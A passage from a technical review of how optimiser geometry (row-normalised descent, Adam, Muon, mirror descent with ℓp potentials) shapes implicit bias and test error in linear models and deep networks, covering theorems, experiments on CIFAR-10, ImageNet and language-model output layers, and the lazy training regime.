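For row-normalised descent, wᵢ and wⱼ point along two nearly perpendicular means of length √d, which gives t ≈ √(d/2)/r. For Adam, the sign vectors have the same length but a smaller product with the mean, and t ≈ √(d/π)/r. For large t, Q(t) shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). The error is therefore about e^(−d/4r²) for row normalisation and e^(−d/2πr²) for Adam. Having k − 1 rivals multiplies these numbers by at most k − 1, which is too little to change the exponents. The ratio of the errors satisfies

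log(error of Adam / error of row normalisation) ≈ ((π − 2)/4π) · d/r² ≈ 0.091 · d/r².

In Corollary 3.3, the constant for Adam is sin²θ/4, where θ is 37 degrees. For Muon, the corollary gives a lower bound on the constant of about 0.070 for k/d = 1, 0.032 for k/d = 2 and 0.021 for k/d = 3.

Two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy even when the ratio of their errors is exponential. If d/r² is 100, Adam's error is roughly 9,000 times the other classifier's, but both are almost never wrong. The choice of optimiser matters in practice only when the noise is strong enough for errors to be common.

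Kim and colleagues tested that case with 60 classes in 20 dimensions, one to five training examples per class, and test noise ten times as strong as the training noise. Here d/r² is only 4, far from the limit the theorem describes. Row-normalised descent still beat spectral descent, Muon, sign descent and Adam on all 30 random datasets. In eleven variations of the noise, class frequencies, sample sizes and dimensions, it kept the highest average accuracy and lost to the spectral methods on at most one dataset in 30. Kim and colleagues chose each optimiser's learning rate on the same examples they used to report accuracy, so the accuracies themselves are somewhat optimistic.

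The analysis also ranks Muon above Adam when k/d is below about 1.225, but does not determine their order above that. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that practitioners usually prefer Adam to Muon for the last layer of a network. They suggested that the mismatch arises because their theory compares only the end points of training, not how fast each optimiser reaches them.

### When Adam wins

Preserving the class means is the right aim only because the noise is equally strong in all directions. If every class has noise with covariance Σ, the best boundary between classes i and j is perpendicular to Σ⁻¹(μᵢ − μⱼ). This gives less weight to noisy directions, a correction that row normalisation does not make.

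Despite this, row-normalised descent still performs best when the strong directions of the class means and the noise are random and unrelated to each other (Theorem 4.2). This holds however uneven the noise is, provided that the means spread over enough directions and each optimiser's weights converge in direction.

Proposition 4.5 gives a case where Adam wins. The class means have variance γₐ in coordinate a, with the γₐ averaging 1. The noise has variance 1 − λ + λγₐ in the same coordinate, so λ = 0 is isotropic noise and λ = 1 is noise with the same profile as the means. Training uses the class means themselves, without noise. Let m be the average of √γₐ and s the average of γₐ². If 2m²s is greater than π, the ranking switches at

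λ_c = (π/(2m²) − 1)/(s − 1).

Row-normalised descent wins below this value and Adam wins above it.

For example, suppose a fifth of the coordinates have γₐ = 4 and the rest have γₐ = 1/4. Then m = 0.8, s = 3.25 and λ_c ≈ 0.65. The table gives the error exponents from the formulas in the proof, as multiples of d/4r². A larger exponent means a lower error.

| Noise | Inputs | Row-normalised descent | Adam |
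|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic (λ = 0) | original | 1 | 0.41 |
| Isotropic (λ = 0) | rotated | 1 | 0.64 |
| Same profile as the means (λ = 1) | original | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Same profile as the means (λ = 1) | rotated | 0.31 | 0.26 |

When the noise has the same profile as the means, the coordinates that best separate the classes are also the noisiest. Adam makes all the weights in a row equally large, which happens to reduce the classifier's reliance on those coordinates. This is still a crude correction, since the best linear classifier would reach an exponent of 1.

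The rotated rows show results after applying one random rotation to all training and test inputs. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so the classification problem is exactly as hard as before and row-normalised descent performs the same. Adam's result changes because its norm depends on individual coordinates. The rotation helps Adam under isotropic noise and hurts it under matched noise, but row-normalised descent does better in both rotated cases. Adam therefore wins only when the strong directions of the means and of the noise coincide and lie along the coordinate axes. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the predicted optimiser won on all 30 datasets at λ = 0.25, at λ = 1, and after a rotation.

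An optimiser that does not depend on the choice of axes has a different weakness. Gradient descent on a linear model, or on a network with a fully connected first layer and a rotation-invariant random start, is rotation invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs leaves its predictions unchanged, at least on average over the random start. It therefore cannot exploit the fact that only a few coordinates matter. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that, when a few coordinates determine the class probabilities and training uses only sampled class labels, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n. In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), two networks, only one of them rotation invariant, reached 85% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. When added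 random pixels doubled the number of inputs, the rotation-invariant network was less able to filter them out.

### Rare classes and early stopping

Muon treats all singular values equally, which was a handicap in the comparison above but can help when some classes are rare. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian classes that have perpendicular means of equal length but differ in frequency. They used squared loss and the exact data distribution instead of a finite sample. When gradient descent starts from zero, the weights for each class at first grow at a rate proportional to the class's frequency, so those for a class with frequency 0.5 grow 2.5 times as fast as those for a class with frequency 0.2. Under spectral descent, the weights for all classes grow at the same rate until each class's weights reach their final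 value.

They proved that, if the rarest class is rare enough, spectral descent has a lower loss than gradient descent, both on that class and averaged equally over classes, until spectral descent has fully learned that class. Until then, the gap grows at least linearly with time. Gradient descent eventually catches up, because both methods converge to the same solution. The advantage therefore depends on stopping early and on giving rare classes as much importance as common ones. This result doesn't contradict the ranking by Kim and colleagues, which compares Muon with row normalisation at the end of training.

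### The last layer of a language model

Kim and colleagues also tested their ranking on language models by retraining only the last layer. They pretrained a LLaMA model with 58 million parameters on web text, froze everything except the output layer, reset that layer to zero and trained it for 22,000 updates. The output layer is a matrix with 32,000 rows, one for each vocabulary token, and 512 columns.

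This is still a linear model, because the frozen layers turn each stretch of text into a vector of 512 numbers that doesn't change during training, and the token scores are the output matrix times that vector. The optimiser solves the same kind of multiclass problem as in the theory, but with features from a network instead of Gaussian vectors. The experiment therefore tests the linear theory on realistic data, but it can't show how geometry affects what hidden layers learn.

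Each optimiser had its own tuned learning rate, and all three saw the same text in the same order. The table gives results on 46 million held-out tokens, averaged over five runs, and results from a repeat on a 134-million-parameter model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The alignment column gives the cosine between wᵢ − wⱼ and the difference between the mean feature vectors of tokens i and j, averaged over a million token pairs.

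| Optimiser | Perplexity, 58M model | Perplexity, 134M model | Alignment, 58M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-normalised, with momentum | 28.647 | 22.380 | 0.357 |
| Muon | 28.703 | 22.410 | 0.350 |
| Adam | 28.720 | 22.415 | 0.355 |

Row normalisation had the lowest perplexity in every run on both models, but the differences were under 0.3%. In one shorter run of 11,000 updates on the smaller model, its lead over Adam was 0.015%.

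The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. Row normalisation aligns best, as predicted, but its cosine of 0.357 is an angle of about 69 degrees, whereas the isotropic theory predicts an angle near zero. Adam's boundaries also align better than Muon's on both models, yet Adam has the higher perplexity.

The maximum-margin theorems also don't strictly apply here, because no weights can fit all of the training data. The smaller model's output layer has 16 million weights and was trained on about 2.2 billion tokens, and the same context can precede different next tokens. The loss is convex in the output weights, so with enough training all three optimisers should approach essentially the same minimum. The small gaps between them may partly reflect how quickly they converge.

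### Label noise and the sparsest solution

The mechanism described so far suggests choosing the geometry that most favours sparse weights when only a few coordinates matter. That geometry can be the wrong choice if the training labels contain errors and the model has to fit those labels exactly.

*Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) studies the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓp norm, which is where ℓp mirror descent from zero ends. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors, and the target is the first coordinate plus random noise, so the true weights are as sparse as possible, (1, 0, …, 0). Without noise, p = 1 is the best choice. With a fixed amount of noise and d growing as n^β for some β > 1, the squared error of the p = 1 solution shrinks only like 1/log(d/n), and the p = 2 error does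 not shrink.

Values of p between 1 and 2 can do much better. Theorem 2.1 shows that, for fixed p within a suitable range, the squared error is of the order of the larger of

d^(2p−2)/n^p and n/d,

up to logarithmic factors. The expression d^(2p−2)/n^p measures how much of the true signal the solution loses, and decreases as p approaches 1. The term n/d comes from fitting the noise, and its hidden constant can grow very quickly as p approaches 1. For d = n² and p = 1.1, the two are n^(−0.7) and n^(−1), so the error falls roughly like n^(−0.7). The best possible rate for any method is close to 1/n.

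The trade-off arises because an interpolating solution must fit the label noise as well as the signal. The ℓ1 solution has at most n non-zero weights, so it fits the noise with a few large ones, which make predictions on new inputs less accurate. The ℓ2 solution spreads the noise over all d weights, but it also spreads the signal and loses most of it. An intermediate norm keeps most of the signal on the first weight while still spreading the noise.

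Donhauser and colleagues proved similar upper bounds for maximum-margin classifiers with randomly flipped labels. In simulations with n = 100 and d = 5000, p = 1 was best without label noise and an intermediate p was best with it. The best p shifted in the same way on a leukaemia dataset with 7,070 features when they flipped some labels. They did not recommend interpolating noisy data, where an explicit penalty that leaves an imperfect fit usually works better. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) extended the ℓp regression result from Gaussian inputs to a broader class that includes random ±1 entries.

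Other work finds the same drawback of a strong bias. Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023), in *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation*, proved that regression with convolutional kernels has this drawback, with the filter size controlling the strength of the bias. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, showed that with label noise, the exact ℓ1 interpolator has a higher error than a solution that stops slightly short of a perfect fit. For data without noise, they constructed a family of norms whose solutions all fit the data exactly. As one parameter of the norm crosses a threshold, the error of these solutions jumps from almost zero to the error of predicting zero everywhere.

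In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) derived the limiting test error of linear regression for any convex potential that is a sum over the individual weights. This error depends on the potential, the ratio of examples to weights, the label noise, the covariance of the inputs and the distribution of the true weights. They also found a lower bound on the error across all such potentials and, under certain conditions, constructed the potential that attains it. That potential depends on the distribution of the true weights, which a practitioner usually doesn't know.

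## First view: the dependence carries over to deep networks

Researchers who hold the first view expect the choice of potential to affect deep networks much as it affects linear models. The main theorem and the first experiments behind this view come from Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*. They proved that, under certain conditions, mirror descent takes a nonlinear model close to the interpolating solution nearest to the starting weights in Bregman divergence. They also trained one deep network with several potentials and found consistent differences in test accuracy. Sun and colleagues later ran similar experiments on four architectures. Akhtiamov and Hassibi gave the original experiment as their reason for studying test error in linear models, so the observation in deep networks came before the linear theory.

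### An identity for every model

The theorem rests on an identity that Azizan and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, had used to analyse linear models. Suppose one step of SMD uses an example with loss L and moves the weights from w_old to w_new. For every interpolating solution w,

D(w, w_old) = D(w, w_new) + D_{ψ−ηL}(w_new, w_old) + ηL(w_new) + ηD_L(w, w_old)

D_L and D_{ψ−ηL} have the same formula as the Bregman divergence D, with L or ψ − ηL in place of ψ. The identity follows from substituting the update rule into the definition of D(w, w_new) and setting L(w) to zero, its value at w. The proof does not use the model's form, so the identity holds for deep networks as well as linear models.

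The last three quantities add up to how much closer the step brings the weights to w. D_{ψ−ηL} is nonnegative if the step size η is small enough to make ψ − ηL convex, and ηL(w_new) is nonnegative because the loss is never negative. ηD_L(w, w_old) is nonnegative if the loss is a convex function of the weights. Squared loss is convex for a linear model, but usually not for a deep network.

Adding up the identity over T steps cancels all the intermediate distances:

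D(w, w₀) = D(w, w_T) + the sum of the other three quantities over all T steps.

If none of these quantities is negative, their sum never exceeds D(w, w₀), however long training lasts. The losses therefore shrink to zero, and the weights converge to some interpolating solution w∞.

For linear models, the same sum shows which solution this is. D_L(w, w_old) depends on w only through the score w·x, and every interpolating solution gives each training example its target as the score. The sum is therefore the same for every interpolating w, so D(w, w₀) and D(w, w∞) differ by a constant. D(w, w∞) is smallest at w = w∞, where it is zero, so D(w, w₀) is smallest there too. This is a second proof that mirror descent on a linear model finds the interpolating solution closest to w₀.

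In a deep network, D_L also depends on how the output curves between w_old and w. Take the squared loss ½r², where r is the target minus the current output. Let q be twice the error one makes by predicting the output at w from the gradient at w_old. Then

D_L(w, w_old) = ½r(r − q).

A linear model has q = 0, which gives ½r². If q is small but nonzero, the sum is almost the same for every interpolating solution, and the end point should be almost the closest one.

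### The two theorems

Azizan and colleagues made this precise for training that starts near an interpolating solution. Their first assumption is that some interpolating w lies within Bregman divergence ε of the initial weights, and that D_L(w, w′) is non-negative for every example and every w′ within ε of w. By Theorem 3, if the step size is also small enough and training keeps returning to every example, the weights stay within ε of w and converge to an interpolating solution. The step size can stay fixed, and the result holds with certainty for any such order of the examples.

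Theorem 4 adds the assumption that the first and second derivatives of the network's output are bounded in the region. Let w* be the interpolating solution closest to the start. The theorem states that

D(w∞, w₀) = D(w*, w₀) + o(ε) and D(w*, w∞) = o(ε),

where o(ε) stands for a quantity that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε goes to zero. If training starts at the minimum of the potential, the end point therefore has almost the smallest potential of all interpolating solutions. For gradient descent, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had already bounded the distance travelled by a constant multiple of the shortest possible distance. The journal version of *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, from 2021, points out that Theorem 4 is stronger, because it brings that multiple close to 1 and places the end point itself near w*.

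A close start may seem a lot to ask, but Azizan and colleagues argued that overparameterisation supplies it. They replaced the network near its starting weights by its linear approximation,

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + J(w − w₀),

where J is the matrix of output gradients, with one row per example and one column per weight. The smallest change of weights that removes the initial errors e has squared length eᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e. The matrix JJᵀ is a sum of p contributions, one for each weight. If the examples are varied enough, one can expect even its smallest eigenvalue to grow in proportion to p. Since e has n entries, the squared distance to the nearest solution is then of order n/p. For 50,000 examples and 11 million weights, this ratio is about 0.005.

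They offered this as a plausibility argument because they assumed the eigenvalue growth without proving it. The argument also requires the linear approximation to stay accurate all the way to the solution. This holds in the lazy regime, so the theory best fits networks whose hidden units change least.

### Where the assumptions fail

The required region does not always exist, although the journal version says it does because w minimises the loss. One example is a model with two weights and output w₁w₂, trained with squared loss to output 1. The point w = (1, 1) is an interpolating solution. At w′ = (1.1, 0.92) the output is 1.012, so r = −0.012. The gradient at w′ predicts an output of 1.008 at w, which is 0.008 too high, so q = −0.016. D_L(w, w′) is then ½ · (−0.012) · 0.004 = −0.000024, which is negative.

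Such points exist arbitrarily close to (1, 1), because the interpolating solutions lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and not on a straight line. The same is true at every other solution on the curve, so this model never satisfies the assumption, and the theorems as stated do not cover even this simple case. This may matter little in practice, because the violation is tiny and the proof uses the assumption only at weights that training visits.

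Potentials with p above 2 cause a separate difficulty because their curvature, (p−1)|w|^(p−2), vanishes at zero. For p = 10 and a weight of 0.01, a typical starting value in the experiments, the curvature is 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Azizan and colleagues used a step size η of 10⁻⁹ for this potential, so ψ − ηL can be convex only if the curvature of the loss with respect to this weight is below about 10⁻⁶. The limit is even lower for weights closer to zero. Part of the proof of Theorem 4 also relies on a small Bregman divergence implying a correspondingly small squared Euclidean distance, which is false near zero for these potentials. The theory is therefore least secure for ℓ10, which gave the best test accuracy of the original four potentials.

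Akhtiamov and Hassibi seem to have taken a modest view of these theorems. In 2023, they wrote that the earlier work had "informally extended" the linear results to deep networks, although Hassibi had co-written that work.

### Does each optimiser end up closest in its own geometry?

To test the theory, Azizan and colleagues trained two networks, each with far more weights than training images. The first, a four-layer convolutional network with 2 million weights, learned to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST from 60,000 images. The second, a standard image classifier called ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, learned to sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes from 50,000 images.

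They drew six random starts for the first network and eight for the second. From each start they ran SMD with four potentials, the ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ10 norms raised to the matching power, using p = 1.01 to approximate ℓ1. Each run used a small fixed step size and continued until the network classified every training image correctly. That gave 24 trained networks on MNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10. They then measured the distance from every start to every end point in all four Bregman divergences.

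The table shows the results for one ResNet-18 start. Each row uses one divergence, and each column is the network that one optimiser produced.

| Divergence | ℓ1-SMD | SGD (ℓ2) | ℓ3-SMD | ℓ10-SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 141 | 9,190 | 41,000 | 234,000 |
| ℓ2 | 3,150 | 562 | 1,240 | 6,890 |
| ℓ3 | 43,100 | 107 | 53.5 | 185 |
| ℓ10 | 6.83 × 10¹³ | 972 | 7.91 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.72 × 10⁻⁸ |

The smallest number in each row belongs to the optimiser with the matching potential, often by a wide margin. In ℓ1 divergence, for example, ℓ1-SMD ended 141 from the starting point, while SGD ended 9,190 from it. The pattern held for every starting point on both datasets, and also when the comparison included end points from other starting points.

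These results agree with the theory but are a weaker test of it than they appear. According to the theory, each end point is almost the closest of all interpolating solutions, but the experiment compares it with at most 31 others. Each mirror descent optimiser limits movement in its own divergence at every step, so one would expect it to end closer by that measure than three optimisers that limit something else.

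The comparison across starts is weaker still. Each of the 11 million starting weights had variance 0.0001, so a start has a squared length of about 1,100, and two independent starts are about 2,200 apart in squared distance. SGD moved the weights by a squared distance of 562. If that movement is unrelated to the other start, the end point should be about 2,760 from it, and the recorded distances are about 2,800. SGD's end points are therefore closest to their own starts mainly because random starts in 11 million dimensions are far apart. ℓ10-SMD moves the weights much further, and its end points are barely closer to their own starts than to others. In ℓ10 divergence, the end point reached from the fourth start is 2.67 × 10⁻⁸ from that start, and the end point reached from the seventh start is 2.69 × 10⁻⁸ from the fourth start.

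The same numbers cast doubt on the assumption that training starts close to a solution. SGD's squared movement was 562 and the squared starting length was 1,100, so SGD moved the weights by about 71% of their original length. For ℓ10-SMD the figure is about 250%. These percentages do not refute the theory, which measures closeness in each potential's own divergence, but they make it less plausible that the network needs only a slight adjustment. They also show that the starting weights were not close enough to zero for the result about the smallest potential to apply. A deep network cannot start at exactly zero, because the gradient of all its connection weights vanishes there.

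The theorems also require a loss that reaches zero at finite weights, but the experiments used cross-entropy, which never does, and they stopped once training accuracy reached 100%. In a linear model, further training with cross-entropy would gradually erase the influence of the initial weights.

### The weights look different too

Azizan and colleagues plotted the absolute values of all 11 million weights for the four ResNet-18 solutions reached from the same starting weights. ℓ1-SMD produced the most weights at or near zero. SGD's distribution looked almost identical to that of the starting weights, and ℓ3-SMD's had shifted away from zero. Under ℓ10-SMD, almost every weight had an absolute value between 0.005 and 0.04.

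The update rule explains the narrow range for ℓ10. The optimiser works on the ninth power of each weight and takes the ninth root after every step, so two weights whose transformed values differ by a factor of a million differ by a factor of less than five. The four networks had the same starting weights and fit the same training images, so the optimiser caused the differences between the networks. This is good evidence that the potential shapes a deep network's weights in the way linear theory suggests, even if the theorems do not strictly apply.

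### ℓ10 comes first and ℓ1 last

These differences in the weights hardly affected test accuracy on MNIST, where all four potentials gave about 99% or more. On CIFAR-10, Azizan and colleagues found a clear and consistent order in test accuracy over the eight starts, with ℓ10-SMD highest, SGD in between and ℓ1-SMD lowest.

The journal version added the ℓ8 and ℓ14 norms. The higher norms again did better than SGD, and SGD did better than ℓ1. The ℓ14 norm beat SGD consistently. Azizan and colleagues reported that the high-norm optimisers also exceeded the best known results for ResNet-18 on this dataset without any other changes to training. They found this remarkable because researchers had designed the architecture with SGD in mind.

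SGD and ℓ10-SMD differed in step size and training time as well as in potential. Larger values of p needed smaller steps, so SGD ran with a step size of 10⁻² and ℓ10-SMD with 10⁻⁹. ℓ10-SMD also trained for about 1,000 iterations, compared with about 500 for SGD. Azizan and colleagues attributed the accuracy differences purely to implicit regularisation, since the loss was the same and every network fit the training set perfectly. That attribution is safe if implicit regularisation means the effect of the whole optimiser, including its step size and training time, but less safe if it means the effect of the potential alone.

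### Four architectures and six potentials

Sun and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2022 with four convolutional architectures and five runs for each setting. They trained every network to 100% training accuracy. In 2023, they published further details, along with similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives test accuracy for CIFAR-10 and validation accuracy for ImageNet, both in per cent.

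| p | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | RegNetX-200MF, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet | MobileNet-v2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 88.19 | 92.63 | 91.16 | 91.21 | 64.08 | 63.41 |
| 1.5 | 88.45 | 92.73 | 90.81 | 90.91 | 65.14 | 65.75 |
| 2 (SGD) | 90.15 | 93.90 | 91.97 | 92.75 | 66.76 | 67.91 |
| 3 | 90.85 | 94.01 | 93.23 | 94.07 | 67.67 | 69.74 |
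| 6 | 89.47 | 93.87 | 92.84 | 93.03 | 66.69 | 67.05 |
| 10 | 88.78 | 93.55 | 92.60 | 92.97 | 65.10 | 62.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst potential ranges from 1.4 points for ResNet-18 to 3.2 points for RegNetX-200MF. The standard deviation across the five runs was at most 0.37 points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. This is solid support for the first claim, that optimisers with different geometries reach different test errors, if "optimiser" includes the training settings used with it.

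The value p = 3 has the highest accuracy in all six columns. Its lead over SGD is clear for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, at 0.7, 1.3 and 1.3 points. For ResNet-18 the lead is only 0.11 points, within the variation between runs. As in the original experiment, the sparser solutions do poorly, with p = 1.1 and p = 1.5 below SGD in every column.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues ran each setting only once, and none of the networks interpolated the data. Training accuracy reached only the mid-70s, so the differences may partly reflect how well each optimiser fit the training set in 120 epochs (passes through the data). Sun and colleagues also switched off momentum, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and other settings that could act as regularisers. SGD lost about 3 points without weight decay, more than the 0.9 and 1.8 points by which p = 3 beat it.

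### The same network with a different winner

Both sets of experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared SGD with mirror descent using the same potential, and their results disagree. Azizan and colleagues found that ℓ10-SMD beat SGD, but in the later experiments SGD reached 93.90% accuracy and p = 10 reached 93.55%.

Sun and colleagues noted that the earlier experiments had used a small fixed step size and many more epochs. They trained for 400 epochs with a step size that rose to 0.1 and fell again, and used the same schedule for every p. Mirror descent subtracts the gradient from the transformed weights, so the same step size has a very different effect on |w|⁹ than on w. Either set-up could have favoured one potential. The disagreement shows that the ranking can change even when the data and the potentials stay the same.

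A smaller experiment in the 2023 paper suggests one way this can happen. Sun and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST with ordinary mirror descent and with a normalised version. The normalised version divides the gradient by the current loss, so it keeps making progress when the loss is small. In linear models, under mild conditions, normalisation at these values of p speeds up convergence without changing the direction that the weights approach. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

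| p | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, normalised | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.65 | 98.37 | 98.68 | 99.19 |
| 2 | 97.95 | 98.34 | 98.99 | 99.23 |
| 2.5 | 98.29 | 98.48 | 99.08 | 99.27 |

With ordinary steps, p = 2.5 beats p = 1.5 by 0.64 points on the fully connected network and by 0.40 points on the convolutional one. Normalisation shrinks these leads to 0.11 and 0.08 points. It also raises the accuracy of every network, and at p = 1.5 it helps more than switching to p = 2.5 does. Much of the apparent effect of p in this experiment therefore probably came from how far training had progressed. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, so the same may not be true of the larger gaps on CIFAR-10.

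### Nobody predicted which potential would win

The second claim, that the best optimiser is the one whose geometry matches the data, has much less support. Akhtiamov and Hassibi could predict which optimiser would suit which Gaussian mixture, but supporters of the first view could make no such prediction for deep networks. Azizan and colleagues thought that ℓ1 might do best, because removing small weights from a network often seems to help it generalise, or that SGD might, because people had tuned the architectures for it. They called the success of ℓ10 counter-intuitive. Sun and colleagues wrote that their theory did not directly predict their results, and left explaining why some values of p do better to future work. In 2023, Akhtiamov and Hassibi still described the relationship between the potential and the test error as unclear.

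In a linear model, ℓ1 does badly when every coordinate contributes a little, and image classifiers may similarly need small contributions from many weights. This explanation is post hoc, and there is no obvious way to check it from the data alone, because a weight in a hidden layer does not correspond to a fixed input coordinate. It also doesn't account for why p = 3 beat p = 10 in one set of experiments and p = 10 beat p = 3 in the other.

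Evidence for the second claim would have to include a reversal caused by the data, such as ℓ1-SMD winning on one dataset and losing on another with the same network and training settings. Sun and colleagues instead found p = 3 ahead on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both datasets are collections of natural photographs, so this is not strong evidence against the claim. The conflicting results for ResNet-18 are a reversal on the same data, and the VGG-16 experiment, discussed later with the attribution of accuracy gaps, also has a different winner.

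The experiments provide no evidence for the third claim, a formula for the test error, and the theorems are only a possible starting point. Theorem 4 locates the end point of training among the interpolating solutions but does not give its test error. Akhtiamov and Hassibi needed a separate calculation for that in the linear case, and it relied on Gaussian inputs. Where the linear approximation of the network holds, one could try a similar calculation with the output gradients at initialisation in place of the inputs. But those gradients are not Gaussian in general, and in very wide networks the same near-linearity can make different optimisers learn the same function.

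## Second view: the effect depends on the training regime and can vanish in very wide networks

According to the second view, whether the potential matters depends on three connected factors: how wide the network is, how far its weights move from their starting values and how long training lasts. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the size of the starting weights can change the implicit bias of plain gradient descent. In the simple networks they analysed, the bias resembles an ℓ2 norm for large starting weights and an ℓ1 norm for very small ones. Making such a network k times wider has the same effect as multiplying its starting weights by √k, according to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020).

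The extreme case is the lazy regime, where the weights barely move. Researchers have proved that a large class of potentials all lead to the same function in this regime.

### How a network can learn while its weights barely move

Take a model with one weight w and output α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed scale factor. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and must raise the output to 1. If α is 1, w must grow to 1.414, and the gradient of the output, 2αw, grows by 41%. If α is 100, w only has to reach 1.005 and the gradient grows by 0.5%, so the output is almost exactly linear in w throughout training.

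Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a general criterion. With squared loss, training is lazy when

κ = (distance from initial output to target) × (size of second derivative) / (size of first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example, κ is 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for the first model and 0.005 for the second.

Width can have the same effect as a large α, depending on how the network's output is scaled. Suppose a two-layer network adds up the contributions of m hidden units and multiplies the sum by a factor α(m). Chizat and colleagues showed that κ is then at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mα(m)). κ therefore vanishes as the network gets wider if α(m) = 1/√m, but it need not if α(m) = 1/m, in which case the hidden units can keep moving at any width. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) adds that even small starting weights can lead to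 lazy training if their sizes differ between layers.

In the lazy regime, the network's linear approximation around its starting weights stays accurate throughout training. This approximation is linear in the weights, though not in the input x, so the theory of linear models applies. One might therefore expect the choice of potential to matter as much as it does in a linear model.

### Many potentials, one function

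Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, proved that for many potentials it does not. They studied a two-layer ReLU network with n hidden units,

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x − b₁) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙ·x − bₙ) + d.

The input weights wₖ start as random vectors of length one. The thresholds bₖ start at random values whose size does not depend on n, and the output weights aₖ at random values of order 1/√n. Mirror flow trains all of them on a fixed dataset with squared loss. The potential is separable and centred at the starting weights, so it is the sum of φ(change in weight) over all the weights. The function φ must have a continuous second derivative that is positive everywhere, as x², cosh(x), hypentropy and many others do.

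By Theorem 2, with probability approaching one as n grows, training fits the data and no weight ever moves by more than a constant times 1/√n. The main conclusion is that, for any given input, the difference between the outputs after mirror flow and after ordinary gradient flow goes to zero as n goes to infinity. This holds for inputs of any dimension, provided the training inputs are all different and the thresholds cover the range of their lengths.

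The proof first reduces the network to a linear model. Each output weight multiplies a hidden value of order 1, so n output weights can change the network's output by a fixed amount if each moves by about 1/n. The input weights and thresholds affect the output only through the small output weights, so their gradients are much smaller and their changes have almost no effect on the output. Training the whole network therefore gives nearly the same function as training the output weights alone. When only the output weights are trained, the model is exactly linear, so by the result of Gunasekar and colleagues, mirror flow reaches the interpolating solution closest to the initial weights in Bregman divergence.

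Up to this point the potential still matters. It drops out because the changes are so small. If Δₖ is the change in the k-th output weight, a Taylor expansion of φ around zero gives

D = sum over k of [φ(Δₖ) − φ(0) − φ′(0)Δₖ] ≈ ½φ″(0) · (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²).

The right-hand side is the squared Euclidean distance times a constant. The constant affects how fast training goes, but not which solution is closest.

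For φ(x) = cosh(x), the exact penalty for a change Δ is cosh(Δ) − 1, and the approximation is Δ²/2. At Δ = 3 these are 9.07 and 4.5, so the approximation is poor. At Δ = 0.01 they differ by less than one part in 100,000.

The choice of solution depends on how heavily the potential penalises one large change relative to many small ones. Squared distance penalises moving one weight by 3s as much as moving nine weights by s each. The table gives the ratio of the first penalty to the second under other potentials. A ratio above 1 means the potential favours spreading the change over many weights.

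| s | x² | cosh(x) | \|x\|³ + x² | \|x\|³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.855 | 2.000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.007 | 1.182 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0001 | 1.020 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.0000 | 1.002 | 3 |

As the changes shrink, training with cosh(x) or |x|³ + x² loses its distinct bias and becomes equivalent to gradient descent. The pure cubic |x|³ has no quadratic part, so its bias is the same at every scale. Theorem 2 does not cover |x|³ because its second derivative is zero at x = 0.

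Liang and Montúfar checked the theorem on five training points with one-dimensional inputs. They trained networks with up to 4,860 hidden units, using the potentials x², |x|³ + x² and x⁴ + x². At the largest width, all three potentials gave almost the same curve, and the weights followed nearly the same paths during training.

For one-dimensional inputs, they also worked out which curve this is. Let h be the trained function minus the initial one. Among all changes that fit the data, training chooses the h that minimises

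∫ h″(x)²/p(x) dx

plus two terms that depend on the slopes and heights of h. Here p(x) is the density of the initial thresholds, which are the places where the ReLU units bend. Curvature is cheap where there are many thresholds and expensive where there are few. The initial distribution of the weights therefore shapes the learned function, but φ does not appear anywhere in the expression.

### Scaling the potential brings the difference back

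The effect of the potential disappears because φ receives only numbers close to zero. Liang and Montúfar prevented this by multiplying its input by the width:

Φ(w) = (1/n²) · sum over k of φ(n · change in weight k).

A typical output weight moves by about 1/n, so at any width the inputs to φ are now of order 1 and the top row of the table above applies.

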